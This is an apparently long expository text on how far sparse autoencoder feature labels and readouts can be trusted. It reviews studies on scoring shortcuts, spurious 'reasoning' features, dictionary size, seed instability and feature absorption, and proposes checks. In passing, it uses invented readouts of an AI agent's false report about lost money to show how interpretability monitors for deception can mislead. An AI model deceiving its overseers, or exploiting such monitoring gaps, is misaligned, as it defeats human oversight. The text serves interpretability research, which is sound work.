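Even before anyone applied SAEs to language models, researchers had reason to distrust the obvious way of labelling a feature, which is to show the labelling model the snippets where the feature was strongest. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated single neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. For neuron 221, the pattern in the top sentences depended on the dataset. Among questions from the website Quora, they were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

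Each list on its own would have supported a confident label. The researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections of text. They also tested random directions in the model's activation space, which we have no reason to think are meaningful. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 82% of the top-ten lists for random directions, 80% of those for neurons, and 14% of lists of randomly chosen sentences.

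Their explanation is partly geometric. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours, so they resemble each other whether or not the direction represents anything.

Many SAE features are probably much cleaner than raw neurons or random directions, but their labels can still be based on too narrow a sample of text. Labels usually come from general web text, while the readouts that attract attention often come from an AI agent's transcripts, which may look quite different.

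A feature may be active on different things at different strengths, so its strongest examples can mislead even within one collection. Paulo and colleagues compared labels written from only the top examples with labels written from examples at all strengths. For one feature, the label from the top examples was about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. The wider set of examples also included "buff" and the television character Buffy. The label written from that set scored 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.74 for the narrower label.

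Sampling from the whole activation range can also produce a worse label. For another feature, the top examples gave a clear label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89 on detection, while examples from the whole range gave a muddled one about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. On average, though, the whole-range labels scored higher. The top-only labels produced fewer false positives on text where the feature was inactive, but they missed more of the text where it was weakly active.

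This matters for a readout because features on an ordinary passage are often far below their maximum strength. In the invented example, "secrecy" has a strength of 4 and a maximum of 40. A label written from examples near 40 may be accurate for those examples but a poor description of what the feature responds to at 4. The relevant examples are those where the feature's strength is close to its strength in the passage.

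### What a good score shows

Detection and fuzzing usually compare snippets where the feature is active with randomly chosen snippets where it isn't. This is an easy test because most features are active on less than 0.1% of tokens, so random snippets tend to have nothing in common with the active ones. The label "finance" might score well even if the feature is only active on overdrafts. Paulo and colleagues suggest drawing the inactive snippets from text that activates a similar feature, which would show whether the label distinguishes overdrafts from mortgages.

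A scorer can sometimes pass a test of a feature's label without using the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small. The site had cut most active snippets so that the strongest token was in the middle. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over active and inactive snippets. The language models that had read the labels were right 83.8% of the time. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code. A rule that only counted marks depends less on that reconstruction and did nearly as well.

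It isn't clear that the language models exploited this shortcut. Chen found only 16 items per scorer where the shortcut pointed to the wrong answer, and the scorers rarely followed it on those items. But a high score isn't proof that the scorer used the label. A simple control is to repeat the test with the labels shuffled among features. On ordinary text without the shortcut, one commercial scorer reached a simulation score of 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so it was clearly using the labels there.

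Scores for individual features are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features in each of two models, varying one part of the procedure at a time. Average scores hardly changed. But when they drew a different random set of examples from the same text, the ten features with the best detection or simulation scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as expected by chance. So an average score can fairly summarize a dictionary even when one feature's score in a readout means very little.

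They also found that fuzzing scores changed a lot when they reworded the labels, whereas detection scores were fairly stable. Paulo and colleagues, however, compared several scores with human ratings of 81 labels and found that fuzzing agreed best. Both findings can hold, because a score can match human judgement on average and still be noisy for individual labels. But fuzzing's sensitivity to wording is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

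#### Labels for a model that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a more basic check in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights, which can't do anything useful with language. They then labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

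In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest models, but the scores were close in many settings. A control version of the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's usual input vector. Its scores were near chance, so the scoring method does not give everything a high score.

A likely reason is that a random network still treats its input consistently. The word "bank" gets the same input vector each time, and random layers transform that vector without erasing the information in it. An SAE can therefore learn a feature for "bank", and the label "the word 'bank'" will be correct. Heap and colleagues show with small artificial networks that random layers can preserve this kind of structure and may sharpen it, but they don't determine which effect matters more in transformers.

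The result implies that a good average score is not evidence that a dictionary has found anything the model learned. The labels may still be right, and SAEs may still find more in trained models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they counted the distinct tokens each feature was active on. Features in the random models were active on one or a few tokens at every layer, while those in the trained models were active on more tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. It is therefore worth checking whether a feature labeled "deception" is active on many different words or mostly on "lie" and "secretly".

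### The case of the reasoning features

Several research groups had found features that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, and described them as reasoning features. In the most thorough attempt to disprove a set of labels, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested that description in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (presented at ICML as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*).

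They began by selecting features in the usual way. They took 1,000 snippets of written-out reasoning and 1,000 of general web text, each 64 tokens long, and recorded each feature's maximum strength on each snippet. They then ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, which is the difference between two averages in units of the typical spread:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

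Here $\bar{a}$ is a feature's average over the snippets of one kind, and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation within the two kinds. They took the top 100 features as candidates and repeated this in 22 configurations, with different models, layers, reasoning datasets and ranking rules.

At this stage, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features in each of the two Gemma 3 models were the same for both reasoning datasets, fewer than one would expect if the features tracked reasoning in general. Maximum strength favours brief spikes, so it may also have favoured features for single words such as "wait".

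#### Inserting words

For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the words and short phrases that activated it most strongly. They inserted a few of these into ordinary text, typically three tokens in a 64-token snippet, and measured how much the feature's activation rose. They tried eight ways of inserting them and kept the one with the largest effect. The modified text contained no more reasoning than the original, so a feature for reasoning should have activated about as weakly on both.

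In the 14 main configurations, between 45% and 90% of the candidates became significantly more active. In the other eight configurations, the range was 43% to 96%. The paper's abstract calls these features "activating", but the effect only had to be small ($d$ of at least 0.2). Between 23% and 66% of the candidates in the main configurations showed a large effect ($d$ of at least 0.8).

In one configuration, layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, the average strength of the candidates rose from 417 on ordinary text to 550 after the insertion, close to the 558 on real reasoning. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on real reasoning, so for many features a few inserted words reproduced only part of the response. These words are clearly a large part of what activates the candidates, though probably not all of it.

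#### Counterexamples on demand

Some candidate features barely reacted to inserted words. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of these from each configuration and had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, look for counterexamples to their labels. Gemini guessed what each feature detected from its strongest examples, then wrote two kinds of test text. The first contained the suspected pattern but no reasoning, and counted as a counterexample if it raised the feature's activation above half its maximum on reasoning text. The second paraphrased a reasoning passage, and counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds per feature and stopped once it had three counterexamples of each kind.

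None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. One was active on passages that split a calculation into steps, but also on "To pack the fragile china securely, I need to wrap the plates separately." Gemini labeled it a detector of language about handling things one at a time. Many other features responded to first-person planning phrases such as "First, I need to", whatever the plan was about.

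#### Why sparsity might favour simple cues

Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose an activation during reasoning has two parts. One is a cue, such as the word "wait", which always lies along the same direction. The other is the rest of the reasoning, which varies from case to case and is spread over many directions. Even if the dictionary has a feature for each of these directions, the sparsity penalty affects the two parts very differently.

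With perpendicular directions and a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of strength, the best solution subtracts $\lambda/2$ from every strength and sets anything smaller than that to zero. Suppose the cue and the rest each have length 1, but the rest is spread evenly over 400 directions, so its typical strength along each is $1/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$. If $\lambda = 0.2$, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.9 and keeps 81% of its squared length. About 95% of the other strengths are below 0.1 and become zero, so the rest keeps only about 1% of its squared length. TopK SAEs have a similar problem, because a limited number of features can't cover hundreds of small components.

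The argument depends on the assumption that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If reasoning had one, the same calculation would preserve it just as well as it preserves the cue. So the mathematics shows how an SAE could pick up the cue and lose the reasoning, but not that this happened. Ma and colleagues present the argument as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how SAEs train.

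#### How strict is too strict?

One objection to this test is that hardly any feature could pass it. To count as genuine, a feature had to activate reliably on reasoning, stay inactive on other text that used the same phrases, and activate just as strongly when the reasoning was reworded. A feature that responded both to the word "wait" and to actual backtracking would fail, even though it would carry some information about reasoning. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out such mixed features, or reasoning spread across many features.

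Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. Someone working out how to pack china is arguably reasoning about china. One of the rewordings for that feature contains only general remarks about shortcuts for multiplying large numbers, with no calculation, so it isn't clear that the feature should have activated on it. It would help to know how often the same search finds counterexamples to a label that nobody disputes, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

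Even if these objections are right, "first-person planning language" describes many of these features better than "reasoning" does. Anyone who finds a "deception" feature by comparing deceptive text with honest text runs the same risk of mislabeling it. Comparing closely matched texts reduces that risk. In the invented example, the message is identical in both cases, so its wording can't explain why "false statements" is active in only one. The text before the message could explain it, though, because only one version mentions a loss.

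### Labels for causes and labels for effects

So far, a label has meant a description of the text that activates a feature. A label can also describe what the feature makes the model write. The two descriptions can be quite different, and readouts rarely indicate which kind they show.

Paulo and colleagues describe a late-layer feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. The text that activates it has no simple description, except that a word about reputation is likely to come next, and its input label scored only 0.6 on detection. A reader who saw that score might dismiss the feature as noise, although its effect is easy to describe.

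One study tested output labels by having the model write text with and without an intervention on the feature. The intervention score is how much more probable a scorer finds the label after reading the altered text than after reading the normal text. The study compared interventions that shifted the model's predictions by the same amount, because a strong enough intervention can make a model repeat one word forever, which is very easy to describe. On average, features with lower fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores. This weak relationship suggests that some features with poor input labels are better described by their effects.

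In the invented message, "secrecy" is an input label, but the feature's measured effect was to make the model more likely to continue with "Don't worry". On that evidence, "reassures the reader" would be just as good a label, and the readout would be much less alarming. Neither label is wrong, because one describes the text that activates the feature and the other describes the feature's effect on the output. A claim that the model was hiding something would need more evidence than the input label.

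### Where labelling fails in practice

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool, described in *DECODE*, for finding out why labels fail. Three researchers with experience of SAEs used it on a dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma-2-9B. For each feature, they could see examples from across the range of strengths, labels from three different language models, and the labels' scores. They sorted features into five groups:

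- well explained;
- incoherent splitting, where two features divide a concept at an arbitrary point;
- missed syntax, where the labels overlook a shared surface pattern, such as a word ending;
- missed context, where the labels overlook a shared topic or tone;
- noisy activation, where the examples have nothing evident in common.

The last group is the most worrying for readouts, because a language model asked to describe unrelated snippets will usually produce a description anyway. Kim and colleagues compared the researchers' judgements with a rule that used only numerical thresholds, mainly on the labels' scores. On a reference set of 233 features, the rule accepted 58% of the noisy features as well explained and correctly identified only 10% as noisy. The researchers correctly identified 67–87%, but they also rejected more of the good labels than the rule did. One author made the final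 decisions for the reference set, with suggestions from a language model, so these percentages measure agreement with careful judgements that could themselves be wrong.

Across the whole dictionary, the study puts 45–51% of features in the well-explained group and 43–46% in the noisy group. These totals are unreliable because each researcher assigned only 85 to 106 features to a final group by hand, and a classifier with poor accuracy on the reference set sorted the rest. Among the hand-sorted features, 18–24% were noisy, but they aren't a representative sample because the tool chose many of them for being difficult.

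Incoherent splitting was rare, but it is hard to spot from a single label. One feature was active on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Each label looked fine until one of the researchers compared the two sets of examples.

The order of reading also seemed to matter. One of the three researchers read the summaries of the machine-written labels before the examples, and later had to reverse three judgements. The other two read the examples first and showed no such effect. Three people are too few to prove much, but reading the examples first takes no extra work.

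### A short procedure

For a feature that an argument depends on, a reasonable check would go as follows:

1. Hide the label. Read some of the feature's strongest examples and some near its strength in the passage under study, then write a description. If nothing comes to mind, treat the feature as unlabelled.
2. Test the description on new text, including text of the same kind as the passage. Delisle and Tan used separate articles for writing and testing labels, and had two language models test each other's labels.
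3. Include difficult negatives. Delisle and Tan used up to 50 snippets in which the feature was inactive but another feature with a similar direction was active. Snippets that share the obvious keywords are also useful.
4. Repeat the test with labels from other features. If the score barely drops, it says little about the label.
5. Insert the feature's favourite words into unrelated text, and reword a passage that activates it. If the feature follows the words and not the meaning, the label should name the words.
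6. State whether the label describes what activates the feature or what the feature does to the output. An output label needs an intervention to support it.
7. Replace the original label with the narrowest description that fits the results, and check whether the argument still works.

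## Checking whether another dictionary gives the same features

Even an accurate label describes a feature of only one dictionary. A second SAE trained on the same activations, with more features or just a different random seed, may divide them differently, so the same passage may give a different readout. The model hasn't changed, so the difference comes from the SAE.

### How size changes a readout

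In feature splitting, a larger dictionary has several narrow features in place of a broad one. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give an unusually clear example in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They trained SAEs of nine sizes on Google's gemini-embedding-2, a model that turns a whole text into one list of numbers. The table shows how often some features were active on inputs that start with particular letters.

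| Dictionary size | Feature | "ah…" | "ab…" | "ap…" | "as…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | "starts with a" | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | "starts with a" | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 | "starts with ab" | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 131,072 | "starts with a" | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |
| 131,072 | "starts with ab" | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% |

For an input that starts with "ab", the smallest dictionary gives the feature "starts with a". The middle one usually gives "starts with ab" and omits "starts with a" about three-quarters of the time, an effect related to feature absorption. The largest usually gives both.

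The size of the dictionary can change the readout. Suppose a model represents a giraffe by adding an "animal" direction and a "giraffe" direction, at right angles and each with strength 1, and represents every other species the same way. A small dictionary has no room for species, so its readout is "animal". A medium one has room for a feature per species, and sparsity favours pointing each feature halfway between "animal" and the species. One merged feature with strength √2 (about 1.41) then rebuilds the giraffe activation exactly, whereas separate "animal" and "giraffe" features would need a total strength of 2. The readout is now "giraffe", and no feature stands for animals in general. A larger dictionary can continue the merging, with features for giraffes in zoos or giraffes in picture books.

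A large dictionary may instead have separate "animal" and "giraffe" features and list both. According to Peng and colleagues, this requires an SAE that can use enough features at once. It also helps if the strengths of the two directions vary independently, because a merged feature can't match both. The limit on active features probably matters as much as dictionary size. Their SAE with 2,048 features could use 32 at a time, while the largest could use 128. When they let the smaller SAEs use 128 as well, the general "a" feature no longer disappeared at middle sizes.

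So whether a readout contains "deception", "insurance fraud" or both may depend on two settings that the researcher chose before seeing the passage. A small dictionary can also mislead by combining unrelated concepts in one feature. One feature in the 4,096-feature dictionary was active on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and a question about Autobots, robots from the *Transformers* franchise. The largest dictionary had separate features for these concepts.

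### Exchanging features between dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that larger dictionaries do more than subdivide the features of smaller ones, so the choice of size affects more than resolution. They used eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

Their method, stitching, adds a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error again. If the error falls, the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, and the enlarged one counts it twice. In that case, they replace the overlapping features with the larger dictionary's versions. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they sorted features by the cosine between their directions.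 For GPT-2, a feature whose cosine with every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to add new information.

By that rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the larger dictionary had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest. One of them was for the phrase "make sure", and the nearest features in the smaller dictionary had cosines of only about 0.3 with it. On text where this feature was active, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.7 to 3.3, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.2 to 2.5. The smaller dictionary was therefore missing some content altogether, and its readout would not have included even a broader label for it.

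Other features in the larger dictionaries each resembled several features in a smaller one, as expected if they were combinations of those features. For example, a dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six features, but a blue square then activates two of them. With nine features, it can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one, which is sparser.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 units and used about four of them to describe each of 49,152 feature directions. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into units for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given the descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20%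 for guessing.

The parts are recognisable, but they don't fully account for the feature. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of what distinguishes "Einstein" from other German scientists may lie in the unexplained 45%. Some of the parts are also odd. The feature for the Android operating system, for example, included a unit for Californian cities. The study covers two fairly small models and no dictionaries on the scale of Anthropic's. It sensibly recommends trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one that suits the task, but this gives readers another reason to ask how a researcher chose the size.

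### Same data, different seed

Unlike an SAE's size, the random seed that sets its starting values is arbitrary, so ideally it would have little effect on the features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, with different seeds.

Features have no natural order, so feature 12 in one SAE doesn't correspond to feature 12 in the other. Paulo and Belrose matched the two SAEs' features with an algorithm that finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if it was matched to the same feature both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

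That threshold of 0.7 is far above chance, since two random directions in the 768-dimensional space of Pythia-160M's activations typically have a cosine of about 0.04. But it still allows a "shared" feature to differ noticeably between runs. Two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart, and each accounts for only half of the other's squared length.

Two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, each with about 32,000 features, shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared 30%. Both results are for MLP outputs, whereas most published readouts use the residual stream. More training increased the overlap on Pythia, while larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced it. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, an average of about 35% of each SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

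A feature with a good label can still be missing from another dictionary. Shared features had better labels on average, but many unshared ones also scored well. One feature was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a detection score of 0.865. Its partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and a quite different label. The feature seems meaningful, but the second run didn't learn it.

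#### The type of SAE

The older ReLU designs are much more consistent across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues measured this on the residual stream of GPT-2, with 16,384 features per SAE and 96 seeds for their main setting. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was 0.7 or more, and unstable if at most 5% did.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
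|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

BatchTopK gave almost the same results as TopK. The ReLU design's stability comes with some loss of accuracy. Even after training on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of TopK's features were still unstable.

These figures are much higher than 30%, but they come from a smaller model and a smaller dictionary, both of which tend to raise the overlap. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, also argue that high consistency is achievable, and report a score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs with suitable design choices. That score is an average similarity between paired features, so it doesn't mean that 80% of features are shared.

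Although unstable features are numerous, removing them damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, in a test that allowed for how rarely they are active. This is an average, so a few unstable features can still be influential, as Delisle and Tan found in the same model. Unstable features also aren't random, since those from one run together cover much the same region of activation space as those from another. Two runs can describe the same region using different directions, just as two surveyors can map the same field using north and east or north-east and north-west. If an unstable feature arises in this way, its activity may reflect something real in the model, but its label depends on which directions that run happened to learn. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect in artificial data, but they don't claim that it explains every unstable feature.

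Comparing seeds also reveals a problem that label scores don't. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The labels could score well on detection, as in Heap and colleagues' experiment, but few of the features recurred in runs with other seeds.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Recurring features could still be wrong, and nobody has a list of a real model's correct features to check them against. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. Some directions appeared often and others hardly ever, as seems to happen in real models. The SAEs had the correct number of features, 3,200, and a matching target of 20 active at once, an advantage real SAEs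 don't have.

All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true directions and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. TopK recovered 99.9% in an easier version where every direction was equally common, so the task wasn't impossible. In that version, BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 directions while explaining about 67% of the variance.

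The artificial features were independent of each other, unlike real ones, so the percentages don't apply directly to a language model. The bias towards common features is harder to dismiss, because a report about an AI system's misbehaviour usually depends on rare ones. TopK did best here, although it is among the least consistent designs across seeds. A dictionary can be consistent without being correct, and vice versa.

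Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and asked how well a partly random dictionary would do. There were three versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions are random and never change, while the encoder learns when to use them.
- **Frozen encoder:** the directions that determine when each feature is active are random, while its threshold and decoder direction are learned.
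- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each feature direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

On one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the best random version scored nearly as high as a normal SAE on label quality (0.87 against 0.90) and on identifying a concept, such as a text's sentiment, from a single feature (0.69 against 0.72). It did about as well as the normal SAE at editing facts by changing features (0.73 against 0.72).

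Those comparisons somewhat overstate how well the random versions did, because no single version was best on every test. The soft-frozen SAE did well at editing, but the one with a fully frozen decoder scored only 0.55. Across all the models and layers, normal SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on identifying concepts and 20 of 30 on editing. They also explained more variance every time.

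The soft-frozen version is also not fully random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have 36% of its squared length in a learned direction, so its cosine with a true feature can reach about 0.6. In both versions with a restricted decoder, the encoder can still learn when each feature should be active, which is what labels describe. Freezing the encoder is the harder test, and only about 30% of that version's features had label scores above 0.7.

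Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment of SAEs, and the results support that reading. Training does improve a dictionary, but a feature with a convincing label and a measurable effect could also have come from a dictionary whose directions barely moved from their random initialization.

### Evidence for a stable core

Peng and colleagues give the best argument so far that SAE features are not arbitrary. They assume that each of a model's representations is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a very long list. Under that assumption, they prove that a dictionary too small for the whole list should still recover the most common atomic features, and that a larger one should keep these and add rarer ones.

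The proof guarantees that a dictionary of size $m$ recovers atom $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

where $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which the atom is active, $M$ is the total number of atoms, listed from the most to the least common, and $C$ is a constant. In words, an atom has to be common compared with everything that doesn't fit in the dictionary. The guarantee is quite weak. If frequencies fall as $1/i^2$, the sum is roughly $1/m$, so the condition becomes $i \le \sqrt{m/C}$. Even with $C = 1$, a dictionary of 131,072 features is sure to contain only the 362 most common atoms. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more than the theorem promises.

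The experiments are more persuasive than the guarantee. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on two embedding models, Gemini's and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. In the 4,096-feature dictionaries, 73% of feature directions for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features, at the same cosine threshold of 0.7. Matching features by whether they were active on the same texts gave 60% and 66%. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, compared with typically 1% for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions with the most variance.

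The largest dictionary also contained families of related features, such as "Food", "Potatoes" and "Hash browns / rosti". A readout from it can list a concept at several levels of generality, which is what a reader would want.

This contradicts Paulo and Belrose less than it first appears to. 70% of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, which would be about 2% of a dictionary of 131,072. The larger dictionary could contain these features in every run while most of its others depended on the seed. Together, the two studies suggest that it is useful to ask how common a feature is. A feature for "bank accounts" is a good candidate for the set that appears in every run, while one for "secrecy about lost client funds" probably isn't.

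It is not yet known whether the result carries over to language-model activations, and Peng and colleagues name residual streams as the next thing to test. An embedding model produces one summary of a whole text, while a language model produces an activation for every token. Those activations also encode position and help predict the next word, and they may contain the massive values that cause problems for TopK SAEs. The stable features in GPT-2 are encouraging. The falling overlap in larger dictionaries on Pythia is less so, although it comes from a different part of the model.

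Theory doesn't settle how far splitting can go, either. Peng and colleagues' proof assumes a limit on the number of active features. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) instead considers SAEs that penalise total feature strength, and concludes that if the dictionary can be any size, having one feature per data point can be optimal. As with the merged "giraffe" feature, a single feature pointing in the activation's direction incurs a smaller penalty than two. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that in experiments on tiny networks, the number of features stopped growing with dictionary size when the penalty was strong enough, but kept growing when it was weak. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, attribute splitting to sparsity limits that are too tight. There doesn't currently seem to be a simple rule for setting the sparsity of an SAE on a real model.

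### Whether the model uses these units

Even if every seed and size gave the same features, those features might not be the units the model computes with. An ordinary SAE learns only from activations at one place in the model, so it has no information about what later layers do with them.

A feature could recur in every new dictionary for reasons unrelated to the model's own calculations, because each dictionary would have the same limitations. For example, if two quantities always rise and fall together in the training text, an SAE may learn a single feature for the pair because that describes the activations efficiently, even if the model treats them as unrelated. An SAE may also learn a "blue square" feature when later layers read colour and shape separately, since one active feature is sparser than two. Or ten neurons might jointly compute the square of a number, while the next layer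 reads only one combination of the ten. The activations alone don't reveal which combination it reads.

One response is to give the method more information, for example by training on several layers together or by decomposing the model's weights. Another is to stop training dictionaries and read the model's neurons, the individual units of the small network in each layer. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues for this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He disputes superposition, the main reason for using SAEs. He argues that the most famous examples of neurons that each had several unrelated meanings, from the early image model InceptionV1, came from flaws in the architecture and weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in the model's last layer became easy to interpret.

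Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately) have one main job, and about 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis and acknowledges that these numbers come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

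A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has more systematic evidence. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, a language model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. Activations simulated from such descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron.

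This differs sharply from the 2.5 patterns per neuron that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT, but some of the tests are easy to pass. The 95% comes from comparison with random text, which is as easy a test for neurons as for SAE features. The results are best for very strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons do have several unrelated meanings. They also group a neuron's activations by their function in the network, so texts that look unrelated can count as one group. Cammarata is an author of both works, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

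Neurons have the clear advantage of coming with the model, so two researchers who study the same model will have the same list of neurons, whatever seed they use. But the residual stream has no such neurons, and where neurons do exist, a concept could still be spread over many of them. A list of the ten most active neurons would need the same care over ranking and labels as a list of SAE features.

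### Repeating a reading

Someone with an SAE readout can test it by producing it again with two other SAEs, one trained from a different seed and one of a different size. The SAE with the different seed should have the same model, layer, training data and design as the original. Released collections don't always include one. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. A dictionary several times larger or smaller is enough to show splitting, if the number of active features is reported for both sizes.

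It is best to make the new lists with the original ranking rule before looking for matches. Otherwise it is easy to search 100,000 features until one has a suitable label. The next step, for each feature that the argument depends on, is to find the feature with the nearest direction in the other dictionary and check whether both are active on the same tokens. Cosine similarity alone isn't enough, because two features can point in similar directions but be active on different text.

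For the invented message about the lost money, the comparison might look like this:

| Original feature | Nearest feature, second seed | Nearest feature, larger dictionary | Wording to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| "false statements" | "untrue claims" (cosine 0.86) | "false claims about money" (0.74) | "false statements" |
| "missing money" | "lost or stolen money" (0.91) | "embezzled funds" (0.72) | "missing money" |
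| "secrecy" | "whispering" (0.31) | none active | none |

The first two features can be kept, described only in as much detail as all three dictionaries support. Switching to "embezzled funds" because it sounds more specific would be a mistake, since only one dictionary makes that distinction. "Secrecy" has no counterpart, so any claim that relies on it depends on a single training run. It may still reflect something in the model, as the unshared feature for Supreme Court citations probably did. A researcher could check whether several features in the second dictionary jointly cover the same direction, but would then have to find a new label for the group.

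The test takes a modest amount of compute for small models. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU for each of their SAEs. Outsiders can't run the test on a closed model such as Claude because they have no access to its activations, so the company that publishes the readout would have to do it.

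## Deciding what a silent feature means

A feature can have an accurate label, reappear in other dictionaries and still be inactive on text that plainly fits the label. So if an AI agent sends a false report and no "deception" feature is active, people may wrongly conclude that the agent made an honest mistake.

How well silence supports that conclusion depends on the feature's sensitivity, which is how reliably it fires on text that fits its label. A list of the feature's strongest examples can't show this, because the feature fired on all of them.

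### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, a general feature stays silent on inputs where a more specific feature represents its content instead. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this using the task of naming a word's first letter, which always has a clear answer. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the activation at the new word. For each letter, they trained a probe (a simple classifier fitted to labelled activations) and found the SAE feature whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.

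One of these features looked like a detector for words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines how often a detector is right when it fires with the share of true cases it catches, was 0.81 out of 1. But it was silent on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A feature that responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar variants was active instead. Its direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main feature's cosine. But it fired about five times as strongly as the main feature usually does, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction.

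Ablating the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the right letter far more than ablating any other feature did. When the researchers first removed the part of the feature that lay along the probe's direction, ablating the rest had little effect. So the model used the first-letter information, but anyone searching the readout for "starts with S" would have missed it, and they couldn't have inferred it from the label "short" either.

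The researchers then automated the search:

1. Find the feature, or the few features, that best classify a letter.
2. Collect the words on which all of these are silent but the probe is right.
3. For each word, estimate the effect of ablating each active feature.
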